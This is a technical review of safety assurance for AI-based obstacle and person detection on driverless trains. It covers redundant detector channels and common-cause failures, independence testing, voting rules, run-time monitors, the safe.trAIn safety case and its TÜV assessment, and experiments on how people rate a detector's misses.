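Gleirscher and colleagues build each module from two channels, each consisting of a camera and a program that interprets its images. One channel uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing, whose steps engineers write by hand. A simple comparison program, called a voter, reports an obstacle if either channel does and signals a fault if the channels contradict each other for long. Three modules feed a second voter, which brakes the train unless all three report a clear track.

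To find out how a module could report a clear track by mistake, the researchers drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the failures and combinations of failures that lead to a given accident. It includes broken cameras, bad wiring and a faulty voter. They then built a Markov model, which lists the states a module can be in and the probability of moving from one to another, and calculated the chance of a miss. Nearly all of it came from both programs overlooking the same obstacle, so a simple formula gives almost the same result:

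misses per hour = obstacles per hour × (miss rate of one channel)ⁿ, where n is the number of channels

The example assumes a 4 per cent miss rate and two events a day, each either an obstacle or a spell of degraded images.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing an obstacle | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module (two channels) | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules (four channels) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
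| Three modules (six channels) | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the rate with three modules is about 300 times lower than required. Gleirscher and colleagues justify this target by saying that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. That is true of the people on board, but a freight train is no less dangerous to a person on the track.

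The assumption of two events a day is cautious, since the safe.trAIn team expected a regional train to meet a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. The 4 per cent is an example value, chosen when published error rates suggested that no channel could get below 2 per cent. The final figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures an hour also excludes failures of the second voter. Even equipment at the highest safety integrity level may fail dangerously up to 10⁻⁸ times an hour, about 30 times that rate. The final figure is therefore too optimistic, though the system would still meet the target.

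### Measuring how often one channel misses

The calculation needs a trustworthy miss rate for each channel. The obvious method is to show the channel many random images and count the misses. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a longer report on the same design, put the number needed at about 370,000. The standard formula for estimating a proportion gives much the same answer, for a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points and 99.9 per cent confidence:

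n ≈ 3.09² × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 367,000

Peleska and colleagues object that this count does not show whether the images tested everything the network has learned. They instead divide the possible images into classes, placing two images in the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without ever changing the network's answer. Some classes contain only images the network classifies correctly, and others only images in which it misses a person.

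The tester then draws random images until every known class has appeared, which is an example of the coupon collector's problem. The same analysis helps to estimate whether a class is still undiscovered. In the worked example, the tester draws five batches of 90,000 images. A class that makes up one image in 10,000 would almost certainly appear in every batch. A class that makes up one in 100,000 has about a 40 per cent chance of being absent from a given batch, but only a 1 per cent chance of being absent from all five. Peleska and colleagues conclude that any undiscovered class must make up about one image in 100,000 or fewer, and they count it as a miss to be safe.

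This is a sensible way to look for unknown error modes, but the example uses fictitious classes. The researchers had tried their method of finding classes only on a network that reads handwritten digits. They expect even future tests to need many altered or artificial images, which makes it harder to argue that the sample represents the railway line.

The example also measures misses as a share of all images, including those of empty track, but the hazard calculation needs misses as a share of images with an obstacle. If half the images show empty track, misses in 2 per cent of all images amount to a 4 per cent miss rate. The calculation also applies this single-image rate once to each obstacle, although a train's camera captures each obstacle in hundreds of related frames.

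### What a shared cause does to the result

None of these problems matters as much as the assumption that the channels fail independently. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 per cent of people. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01 per cent of encounters. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as fog, darkness or a gap in the images used to train them. Both detectors then miss in 0.1 per cent of encounters because of the shared cause, and the remaining misses coincide by chance:

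0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108, or 0.108 per cent

The second detector now cuts the miss rate by a factor of about nine instead of a hundred. Adding more detectors with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared 0.1 per cent remains. The effect on the freight train result is much larger, because that result comes from multiplying six miss rates.

| Share of misses with a cause common to all channels | Two detectors, each missing 1% | Six channels, each missing 4%, two events a day |
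|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |
| 1% | 0.02% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| 10% | 0.108% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |

If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, the six channels together miss about a million times as often as calculated, and more often than a single module with two truly independent channels. To meet the target, the shared cause could account for at most one miss in about 33,000.

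Two detectors can miss the same person more often than independent detectors would, even if they don't always fail together. Suppose a tenth of encounters take place in poor light, where each detector misses 9.1 per cent of people, and the rest in good light, where each misses 0.1 per cent. Each detector then misses 1 per cent overall. Even if their errors are unrelated within each kind of light, both miss the same person in about 0.083 per cent of encounters, roughly eight times the 0.01 per cent expected from independent detectors. An assessor therefore can't multiply overall miss rates to find the combined rate when some encounters are harder than others for both detectors.

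Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one camera to detect fog, because successive images show no distinct shapes, or heavy snow, because it looks like random noise. The train would then make an emergency stop. This works when the whole image is useless, but thin fog can hide a person 600 metres away while leaving the nearby rails sharp. Someone in a dark coat at night may produce no sign of a fault.

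### Making the detectors differ

Using different sensors can remove some shared causes of failure. Radar works in the dark and is much less affected by fog than a camera, and a thermal camera needs no daylight. Peleska and colleagues suggest pairing a camera with radar as one way to make a module's channels independent. However, a bridge pier or a bend can hide a person from every sensor on the train.

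Sensors beside the track avoid that problem. *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, an article on CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes SMART2, a project that combined one detection system on a train with two at strategic places along the line. On a 5-kilometre test stretch in Serbia, the three systems together could detect obstacles more than two kilometres away, including a bicycle on a level crossing and a fallen tree.

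Conventional image processing avoids another shared cause of failure, gaps in the training data, which two neural networks can easily have in common. All four published railway systems described earlier use RailSem19, which contains few people, so pairing two of them might not help much with detecting someone lying on the rails. But if a conventional program and a network process the same dark image, the darkness can still cause both to fail.

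A poor detector can be useful if it fails for different reasons from the detector it is paired with. If one detector misses 10 per cent of people and another, failing independently, misses 1 per cent, together they miss 0.1 per cent. That is slightly better than two 1 per cent detectors that share a tenth of their misses. A developer choosing a second detector should therefore check how well it detects the people the first one misses before considering its overall score.

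### Testing for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether two channels are independent by comparing explanations of their answers. For each image, a program identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. The tester then uses a chi-squared test, a standard statistical check, to see whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developer has to retrain the network or change its structure. The idea is that one channel might recognise a vehicle by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille, so a problem that makes one fail may not affect the other.

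Comparing the pixels that two channels rely on could expose channels that work in nearly the same way, but it does not establish that their misses are independent. A channel that relies on a person's legs and one that relies on the head use different pixels, yet both fail if the person is too dark to see. The comparison may also reject good pairs, because both channels ought to rely on pixels that show the person, and these tend to be in the same part of the image.

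Counting joint misses is a more direct test of whether two detectors fail independently. A tester can collect 100 encounters that the first detector missed and count how many the second also missed. If each detector misses 1 per cent of encounters and they fail independently, the second should miss about one of the 100. If a tenth of the first detector's misses have a cause that also makes the second miss, it should miss about 11. Collecting 100 misses takes around 10,000 encounters, but staged scenes at dusk, in thin fog or with people lying down can reveal a serious shared weakness much sooner.

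The degree of independence that the freight train needs is hard to confirm by testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a shared cause accounts for less than one miss in 33,000, a tester would need about 100,000 misses by one channel, none of them shared by all six. At a miss rate of 4 per cent, that takes 2.5 million encounters. Reasoning about possible causes can't fully replace this testing, because understanding of why detectors fail and how their errors spread is still fragmentary, as the computer scientist Martin Fränzle notes in the talk abstract *What constitutes a viable statistical guarantee?*

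Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway electronics, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so a developer cannot use it to justify multiplying the error rates of badly trained networks. They therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows for errors left over from training. A developer can make the argument under that standard, but still has to supply evidence that the networks' errors are independent.

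### Braking when any channel flags a person

If the train stops whenever any one detector flags a person, the system misses fewer people but makes more mistaken stops. The following figures assume that each detector misses 4 per cent of people and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of empty scenes, and that all errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | People missed | Empty scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
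| One detector | 4% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.16% | 2% |
| Both of two | 7.8% | 0.01% |
| Any of three | 0.006% | 3% |
| At least two of three | 0.47% | 0.03% |

The two-out-of-three rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single detector. Peleska and colleagues consider using it for the freight train's three modules to avoid unnecessary stops. If each channel had a 4 per cent miss rate, the rule would produce about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, more than six times the target. To meet the target, each channel's miss rate would have to fall to about 2.5 per cent. Both calculations assume that the channels' errors are independent.

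False alarms add up across channels and images. In Peleska and colleagues' fictitious test data, 2 per cent of images cause a false alarm. Six channels with that rate would together flag about 11 per cent of images, or more than one a second at ten images a second. Limiting the train to one false stop every 100 hours would require each channel to raise a false alarm in no more than about one in 22 million images, if errors in successive images were unrelated. A real system would have to wait for several flagged images before braking, so the train would travel further before it stopped and the system may miss more people.

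The train can also respond in stages. In Peleska and colleagues' design, the train slows with its ordinary brakes when it detects a distant obstacle, which gives the track time to clear. It stops only if the obstacle remains, and uses the emergency brakes only if the obstacle is too close for the ordinary ones. A brief false alarm then delays the train but does not stop it on the open line.

### Checking a learned detector with other software

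A second program can check the first one's work instead of looking for people itself. In *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?*, the French safety software company CLEARSY describes a study it carried out for the International Union of Railways. A neural network has to present its result in a form that a separate safety controller can verify from the same input. Safety then depends only on the controller, so nobody has to justify how the network works inside.

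For its trial, CLEARSY (2026) chose the task of showing that the track is clear. This is a safe choice because the train has to stop unless the network shows a clear track. But the approach depends on a thorough check. A controller that verified only that both rails were visible and unbroken, for example, would accept an image of someone lying between them.

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, developed supervising software for cars, spacecraft and trains. According to AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023), the project's railway demonstrator was meant to detect people and obstacles on the track and at the train doors, and estimate where they are. Its safety pattern, a reusable design for a safety function, combines deep-learning software with conventional safety-related software.

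CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's official account of its first 18 months, distinguishes three roles for the learned component. It can supply extra information about safety, intervene in managing safety, or carry out the safety function itself. The third role needs the most evidence, and a detector has that role if it alone decides whether a driverless train brakes.

Explanation in SAFEXPLAIN mainly means information about whether to trust a prediction while the system is running. The software makes three checks:

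- whether the input differs from the training data, as when a dog appears before a system trained only on people
- whether the model can make a trustworthy prediction even though the input looks familiar
- whether the image contains enough information, which it may not if objects overlap

If a check fails, the supervising software could slow the train or use another sensor for the decision. This makes the check more useful during a journey than a picture of important pixels, which somebody would have to interpret. The check is less useful to an assessor who wants to know why the detector misses people lying down.

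Misses are also harder to check than detections. If a detector mistakes a signal post for a person, the software can examine the box drawn around the post. But a missed person has no box, so the software has to detect a problem with the image or with the model's confidence that the track is empty. An ordinary daylight scene with someone lying between the rails may contain nothing that these checks would flag as unusual. The checks can also raise false alarms. At ten images a second, a check that wrongly rejects one image in 1,000 would do so every 100 seconds on average.

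*BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (insideHPC, July 2025) describes the project's Core Demo, a small modular demonstrator of the safety pattern and the monitoring during operation. The project mainly produced methods and tools. AIKO, one of the partner companies, lists guidelines, software libraries and tools, which the partners tried out in the three case studies. Another partner, exida Development, released *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), an open catalogue of situations for testing whether a system works as intended, with a part for railways. A railway that adopts these tools would still have to measure how many of its own detector's misses the checks catch and how often they stop a train unnecessarily.

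## The safe.trAIn safety case for a driverless regional train

To judge a whole train, an assessor needs one safety case that combines redundancy and run-time checks with tests and explanations. The safe.trAIn project, which set the 1 per cent target, tried to build one for a driverless regional train on an open line. The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, three months longer than planned, partly because test data arrived late. Railway News' *Driverless Trains* (2022) gives its budget as €23 million and lists Siemens and 16 partners. The partners included research institutes, standards bodies and three German inspection companies, TÜV NORD, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland.

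The system had two safety objectives, to detect people on the track and to detect heavy obstacles that could injure passengers. Meller and colleagues quote the German rule that requires drivers to watch for irregularities that could endanger the train. This rule covers a fallen tree more clearly than a trespasser, but Zeller expects the public to accept driverless trains only if they also protect people on the track.

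One neural network marks the track in each camera image. Other detectors, some learned and some conventional, look for people and large objects in camera images and in data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A fusion program combines the results into one model of the surroundings, and the system checks where each object is. An object in the danger zone triggers an immediate reaction, while one in a wider warning zone only makes the system prepare to react. The child on the gravel might be in the warning zone, which would not trigger a reaction. Both zones depend on the track detector, so if it places the rails two metres too far to the left, a person whom another detector has found can end up outside the danger zone.

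### Five parts of one argument

| Part | What the developers have to show |
|---|---|
| Process | Every step of development dealt with the known weaknesses of machine learning |
| Redundancy | Different sensors and detectors make up for each other's misses |
| Understanding of causes | The system gives the right results for the right reasons |
| Testing | Tests with real and simulated data cover the operating conditions well enough |
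| Monitoring in operation | Software detects when the train meets something outside those conditions |

Zeller wants the five parts to compensate for each other's weaknesses. This is sensible, because no single part could support the safety argument alone, but it works only if the parts have different weaknesses. For example, if testing cannot cover people lying down in fog, then redundancy, explanation or monitoring must cover this case.

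### From a general concern to a piece of evidence

For the process part, the project used a method from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), which is meant for AI-based systems in general. An AI safety concern is a problem specific to AI that could make a system less safe. The safe.trAIn list has 22 concerns, including inaccurate data labels, poor model design choices and lack of robustness. The developers take each concern through four steps, shown below for the track detector in fog.

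1. A team of AI, safety and railway experts decides whether the concern matters for this use. Lack of robustness means that a model gets worse when conditions change. It matters here because a regional train runs in fog and heavy rain, which a vehicle inside a factory never meets.
2. The team divides the concern into specific goals. Schnitzer and colleagues separate deliberate attacks, known natural disturbances and disturbances that nobody has thought of yet. They set attacks aside because the project's risk analysis rated them as very unlikely. The natural disturbances include sensor noise, poor light, dirt on the lens and bad weather. For fog, the goal is that the track detector works well enough in any fog in which the train may run.
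3. The team turns the goal into a verifiable requirement, which has a yes-or-no answer. Here, the detector's average score on a set of fog images must reach a threshold. The score is intersection over union, the measure that Valach and Gruber used for rails, applied to the marked track and the true track.
4. The developers run the test. If the detector falls short, they improve it, for instance by training it on more fog images, and test again until it passes. The result becomes evidence in the safety case.

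Suppose the team sets the threshold at 0.80 and the detector scores 0.84. It passes, but it could still be failing completely at a distance. With the wide lens used at Görlitz, if the camera points straight ahead along a level track, the track beyond 100 metres makes up only about 0.2 per cent of the track's area in the image. Fog could hide all of that stretch and the score would barely change, although on a fast train the detector needs to locate the track several hundred metres ahead.

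The remedy is to go back to the second step and add a goal for distant track, with a score calculated for that part of the track alone. Schnitzer and colleagues tell developers to keep dividing a concern until a measurement gives meaningful evidence, but this depends on someone on the team noticing that the first measurement doesn't give such evidence.

### Where experts set the threshold

Schnitzer and colleagues leave the fog threshold to the team, but say it should reflect how likely the condition is and how serious its effects are. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, explain that setting the threshold takes expert judgement because it is often unclear how a concern affects the safety of the whole train. In the example, the same detector would have failed if the team had chosen 0.85 instead of 0.80.

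In principle, the team could work backwards from the 1 per cent target. With invented numbers, suppose that:

- 2 per cent of encounters happen in fog
- the detector misplaces the distant track in 30 per cent of those
- half of these errors put the person outside the danger zone

The fog problem alone would then cause misses in 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.3 per cent, of encounters, almost a third of all the misses the target allows. A team with these figures could calculate how much the detector has to improve. Without them, the threshold is based on what experienced people consider good enough.

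Some requirements depend entirely on judgement. To guard against poor model design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that a set number of independent experts approve the developers' reasons for their choices. They also warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, and they want the experts to discuss the evidence together and record why it is sufficient, which makes the judgement easier to check. Schnitzer and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't estimate how likely the system is to cause harm. Even if a detector met every requirement, an assessor would not know its probability of failure on demand.

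### Simulated fog and the gap to real images

Real images of every kind of bad weather are scarce, so Schnitzer and colleagues propose altering real images, for example by changing their brightness and contrast. Fog is harder to imitate because it fades distant things more than near ones. By the standard formula, when visibility is 1,000 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps about 86 per cent of its contrast, while one 600 metres away keeps 17 per cent. Lowering the contrast evenly across the image would therefore make the nearby track too faint and a distant person too clear.

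The safe.trAIn project recorded real scenes at a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, where a vehicle with sensors approached dummies of people and cars. Unlike the Görlitz recordings, these show what a camera sees as it nears an obstacle. The project added synthetic images to cover more situations. As with all simulated data, a detector may do well on these images and badly on real ones, which is known as the reality gap.

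Schnitzer and colleagues set two requirements for showing that the gap is harmless. The first is that the detector's scores on real and synthetic images differ by no more than a set amount:

|score on real images − score on synthetic images| ≤ threshold

Similar scores are not enough, because a person detector could find 90 per cent of people in both sets while missing those lying down in the real images and those in dark clothing in the synthetic images. The second requirement therefore has the tester compare which of the network's artificial neurons respond to each set of images, and how strongly. If the two patterns differ by more than a threshold, the synthetic images are suspect.

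The project could not show that its synthetic images were close enough to real ones. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, nobody else has published a sufficient demonstration either. The problem is partly circular. To check simulated fog against real fog, a developer needs real fog images of similar scenes, and with enough of those would hardly need the simulation. (A few hundred real images could still expose a large gap.)

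This affects the robustness argument too. Zeller and Schnitzer count lack of robustness among the concerns that existing methods can deal with. But if the fog images are simulated and nobody has shown that they resemble real fog, a passing score on them is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform in real fog. Zeller and Schnitzer list robustness and synthetic data as separate concerns, although the evidence for robustness depends on the synthetic data.

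### Right for the right reasons

The part of the argument about causes is meant to catch a detector that gives correct results but relies on the wrong features, such as one that finds track workers by their orange jackets. Zeller accepts that nobody can explain the whole system from camera to brakes, so the developers examine it component by component. They must make each component's inputs and outputs visible, with more detail for components that matter more for safety, and apply explanation methods where these are possible and meaningful. A railway expert and a specialist in perception systems then review the behaviour together.

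Siemens Mobility also built one person detector whose design makes it easier to explain. It is a radial basis function network with only three layers. The middle layer measures how close an input image is to a set of reference points, so an engineer can see which ones the image resembled. Most of the other learned components were deep networks, for which the project needed separate explanation methods.

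A saliency map is a picture that shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output most. safe.trAIn used saliency maps to examine the track detector. The tester computes the map, keeps only the pixels above a cut-off and compares them with the true track area, again by intersection over union. Suppose the true track covers 10,000 pixels, the map keeps 8,000 and 6,000 of those are on the track:

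6,000 ÷ (10,000 + 8,000 − 6,000) = 0.5

Zeller describes the aim as finding out what portion of the network's attention goes to the track, but the score does not quite measure that. In the example, 75 per cent of the influential pixels are on the track. If the tester raises the cut-off so that only 3,000 pixels remain, all of them on the track, that share rises to 100 per cent while the score drops to 0.3. The score therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, and it can fall even when a larger share of the influential pixels is on the track.

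It is also unclear what score a good detector should have. Masts and the edges of the embankment are useful clues to where a distant track runs, so a network may be right to use them. A network that responds only to the rails might rely on their shine, and so could fail on a rusty siding. The saliency map shows where the influential pixels are, but not which of their properties mattered.

Meller and colleagues write that saliency maps play a decisive role in the safety argument. Zeller's stated aims are only to provide a baseline for later work and to start a discussion. Röhrig, whose team at TÜV Rheinland assessed the safety case, found the maps unconvincing as evidence because their meaning depends so much on who interprets them. Zeller's more modest view seems right, because a map that looks sensible proves very little, although one in which most of the influence comes from a patch of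 sky is a good reason to investigate.

### Testing a network for human concepts

A saliency map explains a network's output for a single image. To find out what a network responds to in general, safe.trAIn used testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a concept that people understand, such as gravel, affects the network's output.

The tester collects one set of images that show the concept and one set of random images for comparison. The network processes both sets, and the tester records the numbers that one of the network's inner layers produces for each image. A simple classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the two sets of numbers. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept images.

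Next, the tester takes images of the class in question, such as "track", and calculates for each one whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for the class:

sensitivity = gradient of the class score · concept vector

TCAV score = images with positive sensitivity ÷ all images of the class

If 80 out of 100 track images have a positive sensitivity to gravel, the TCAV score is 0.8. Even a meaningless direction will raise the class score for some images, so testers also build vectors from random images and check that the real concept's TCAV score is clearly different from theirs.

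Zeller reports that the model had learned all the basic concepts tested for the class "track". The results for the class "obstacle" were more troubling. The project found both concepts tested, a vehicle on the rails and a human on the rails, in one of the network's layers, but with identical scores. Zeller concludes that the network was responding to a context that the two kinds of image share.

The rails are an obvious candidate, since they appear in both. If the network treats any interruption of the rails as an obstacle, it may do well on objects it has never seen, such as a shopping trolley. But it may also miss someone lying lengthwise between the rails, who interrupts neither. The usual test would not reveal this if every person in the test images was standing across a rail.

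However, identical scores do not prove that the network relies on shared context. A TCAV score only counts the images in which a vector raises the obstacle score, so two different vectors could each do so in 95 images out of 100. A tester could compare the directions of the two vectors, which would be similar if both mainly represented rails. The tester could also replace the random images with images of empty track, so that the rails appear on both sides of the comparison and largely cancel out. If a human on the rails no longer raised the obstacle score, the network had probably been responding to the rails.

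Zeller considers TCAV easy to follow for people without data science training, and the only available method that explains a model as a whole. However, it takes a lot of computing, does not work with every model and lacks clear guidelines for interpreting scores or setting thresholds. It also tests only concepts that somebody has thought of. If a tester includes "person lying down" and finds that the network has not learned it, the developers can add such images and retrain, a remedy that the project tried. TCAV is therefore more useful for finding and fixing a suspected error mode than for showing that no error modes remain.

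### An alarm for unfamiliar objects

Monitoring in operation is meant to handle what the developers did not foresee. For this, the research institute Fraunhofer IKS developed PROWL, a program that looks for things outside the operational design domain (ODD), such as objects its definition does not include. PROWL uses an existing large image model trained on general pictures. It stores typical features, called prototypes, for each kind of object in the ODD. It then flags any part of a new image whose features match none of the prototypes, so it needs no examples of the unfamiliar objects.

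In Zeller's railway examples, PROWL flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box, neither of which was in the ODD for that trial. It also flagged parts of a person whose pose hid important features. If the ordinary detector fails to recognise someone curled up on the track, PROWL might still flag the person as an unknown object, and the train could brake.

As the signal box example shows, PROWL can flag equipment cabinets that are normal beside a railway, and a train that braked for each one could not keep to its timetable. Adding cabinets to the list of known objects solves that case, but every line has different sheds, signs and stacked sleepers. Zeller names telling unfamiliar objects from background as one of the main difficulties, along with the extra computing. Limiting the alarm to the danger zone would help, though this again relies on the track detector. The two examples show that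 PROWL can detect unfamiliar objects, but they are too few to establish how often it does.

The project also designed simpler monitors. One checks whether the fusion program's list of objects makes sense over time. It might raise an alarm, for instance, if a person 200 metres ahead suddenly vanished from the list. It could not raise an alarm about a person who had never been on the list.

### The concerns that stayed open

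Near the end of their paper, Zeller and Schnitzer name four concerns that safe.trAIn could not show to be under control.

| Concern | What a demonstration would need | What the project had |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with synthetic data | Proof that results on synthetic images carry over to real ones | A theoretical argument |
| Unreliability in corner cases | A way to find the rare, difficult cases within the ODD, good results on them and a reliable alarm for unfamiliar scenes | No sufficient method |
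| Uncertainty | Control of the different kinds of uncertainty during development, and reliable monitoring on the train | Not addressed |
| Data drift | A monitor that detects falling performance or changed conditions while the train is running | Methods from other work, not yet applied to the train |

The entry on uncertainty is surprising because Meller and colleagues describe estimating uncertainty and passing it from the sensors to the fusion program as a core principle of the design. According to Zeller's slides, the project partly implemented this. The difference may be because calculating a confidence value is much easier than showing that it is low whenever the detector is about to miss someone.

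Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss a fifth concern, concept drift, arguing that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. This is reasonable for human bodies. Clothing and e-scooters do change, but those changes can count as data drift, which remains an open concern.

For the other 17 concerns, the paper names methods or documents that can provide evidence, but this does not show that the resulting evidence is convincing. For example, lack of explainability is one of the 17, yet Röhrig found weaknesses in how well the project could explain its individual learned components.

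The four open concerns also matter more than their number suggests. Missing a person lying on the track is a typical corner case, and real images of this situation are so rare that developers turn to synthetic ones. So the gaps are largest for the rare, fatal misses that make a safety case necessary.

### What the assessors concluded

The three TÜV companies examined the safety case as a trial, not for an actual approval. They started late because the test data and the finished safety case were late. Röhrig concludes that the detection performance was not yet sufficient for the intended use and that the safety case was unconvincing in many respects. The weak points included the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, and tests that were too few and not clearly representative. Röhrig adds that the project considered detection paths that fail in different ways but did not implement them,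 and that it was unclear whether the combined detectors performed better than the individual ones.

TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the system did not reach its required detection range of 600 metres. Even that range is short for a main line. At the braking rate assumed earlier, and with no time allowed for processing, a train can stop within 600 metres only if it is travelling at about 104 km/h or less.

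Both TÜV companies also criticise the project for not examining whether its software tools were reliable enough. Tool reliability matters more here than in conventional development, because an error in a training tool could change what the detector learns without anybody noticing.

Meller and colleagues, who worked for the company that led much of the development, give a milder account. They say the assessment found the approach plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. The accounts are compatible, since Röhrig and TÜV NORD also consider the method promising in principle and want it applied more thoroughly. But the Siemens Mobility report omits the assessors' finding that the safety case was unconvincing. The assessors' criticism deserves particular weight because their companies were partners in the project and had helped define its requirements.

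One of the project's most useful ideas is to add a section, which the assessors call "section 2½", to the technical safety report, which follows the railway standard EN 50129. The section records the uncertainties typical of learned systems, above all dangerous faults that tests revealed but the developers could not fix. Such faults persist because developers cannot change a trained network as precisely as a line of code. Retraining it to find people in fog may make it worse at finding them in the dark. An assessor who knows about the remaining fault can at least impose a condition, such as a lower speed in fog.

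Röhrig and TÜV NORD agree that assessing a learned system involves less checking against rules and more individual expert judgement. Experts therefore set the thresholds, and other experts decide whether they are good enough. Two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same train, with no standard to settle the disagreement.

### What such a safety case can support

The five parts are all weak when a person is lying on the track in fog, so in that case they can't compensate for each other as Zeller hopes. The tests would probably rely on simulated fog, which nobody has shown to be realistic. The explanations gave reason to suspect that the obstacle detector responds to context, but didn't settle whether it does. Redundancy existed mainly as a design. PROWL might flag the person as an unknown object, but the project had no evidence of how reliably it would do so.

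That rules out driverless operation, but the system could still run in what Zeller and Schnitzer call shadow mode, processing ordinary journeys while a driver stays in charge. The recordings would include real fog and signal boxes, and show how often each monitor raises a false alarm. They would contain few people in danger, so they could help more with the concerns about synthetic data and data drift than with the rarest cases.

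Siemens Mobility has taken a different approach in a related project. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) describes plans for trains that leave and return to their parking tracks without a driver. The partners are equipping two regional trains of different series to test how they react to an obstacle on the track. According to Meller and colleagues, the project took over safe.trAIn's method for defining the ODD but uses no AI to detect obstacles. Avoiding AI is easier at low speed, because a train travelling at 25 km/h with the same assumed braking rate stops in about 34 metres, so its sensors don't have to recognise a person half a kilometre away.

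## How people evaluate a detector that misses someone

When an assessment depends heavily on expert judgement, as it did for safe.trAIn, the experts' reliability becomes part of the evidence. XRAISE (Explainable AI for Railway Safety Evaluations) is a project at TU Dresden that studies this. According to TU Dresden's *New project* (2023), it runs from 2024 to 2026 with funding from Germany's Federal Railway Authority. One of its questions is how people can ensure that their own safety assessment is reliable when the technology makes it impossible in principle to supply the relevant evidence.

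*How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three simulated audits of a person detector, run for this project. Müller, one of the two psychologists who interviewed the train drivers, used lay people as the evaluators.

### Three simulated audits

Each experiment had 33 new participants, with an average age of about 28, from the university's pool of volunteers. They learned from a short video that the system's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge risks, such as whether someone might step onto the tracks. The system was supposed to mark every person and no objects.

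Participants then rated 48 sequences of ten still images, each image showing between one and 15 people near a track. Most sequences came from the staged recordings at Görlitz, and the rest showed ordinary passengers at stations. A red ellipse covered each person the system had supposedly found. Müller used no real detector and placed the ellipses by hand to control which people went unmarked.

For every image in a sequence, participants answered "How well has the AI done its job?" on a slider from 0 to 100. They then watched the sequence again, gave it one overall score and explained it in writing. The AI's output was perfect in a third of the sequences and contained errors in the rest. Müller rotated the errors among similar scenes so that differences in the scores would not simply reflect which scenes had errors.

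| Output | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone marked | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Hard-to-see person missed | 66.2 | 65.3 | 71.5 |
| Obvious person missed | 53.9 | – | – |
| Everyone marked, plus one object | – | 78.8 | – |
| Hard-to-see person missed, plus one object marked | – | – | 65.1 |

The hard-to-see people were small, faint, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. Participants scored the detector almost 29 points lower when it missed one of them, and only another 12 points lower when it missed someone in plain sight. Even when the missed person was barely visible, the score was only about 70. This severity is welcome in a safety audit, because being hard to see does not make a person any safer from a train. Participants also did not seem to excuse a miss because of an unusual posture, so they probably would not have excused a detector for missing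 people who are lying down.

A false alarm, such as marking a safety vest or a poster with people on it, lowered the score by about 16 points, much less than a miss did. The comparison is uneven because only two of the 48 sequences had a wrongly marked object in the danger zone, where it might have stopped a train, whereas many of the missed people were on the track. When Müller compared only errors outside the danger zone, misses scored clearly lower than false alarms within 40 metres of the train (68.5 against 77.8), but not farther away.

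Adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the score by only about 6 points. If the effects of the two errors had added up, the score would have been about 55 instead of 65, though this comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments. An audit that collects only a single score may therefore hide much of the effect of a false alarm when the detector has also missed someone.

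The hard-to-see misses were the same in all three experiments, but they scored about 6 points higher in the third, where the alternative was a detector that made both errors. Based on the published spread of the scores, the gap between the second and third experiments is about 2.3 standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. Evaluators may rate a detector somewhat more generously if they have just seen a worse one, although Müller sees no evidence that the other errors in a test affect how people rate a miss.

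### The missed person's position mattered most

Nothing affected the scores as much as where the missed person was. These are the averages for hard-to-see misses in the first experiment.

| Position of the missed person | Under 40 m from the train | 40 to 80 m | Over 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the danger zone | 36 | 57 | 62 |
| Outside it | 69 | 77 | 82 |

The other two experiments produced the same pattern, with gaps of about 40 points between the best and worst positions. In all six cases, the system had failed at the same task, detecting a person. Participants mentioned position more than any other feature of the scene in their written explanations. Müller concludes that they may have replaced their assigned task, finding people, with the broader task of avoiding collisions. Müller and Klausing later linked this to substitution bias, the tendency to answer an easier question instead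 of a complex one.

Some participants strayed further from the assigned task. A few deducted points because the system had marked people who were obviously not in danger, even though a person detector should mark everyone. Several wanted it to mark dangerous objects, or objects that might contain a person, such as a pram. An audit based on such scores can penalise correct output and overlook some false alarms.

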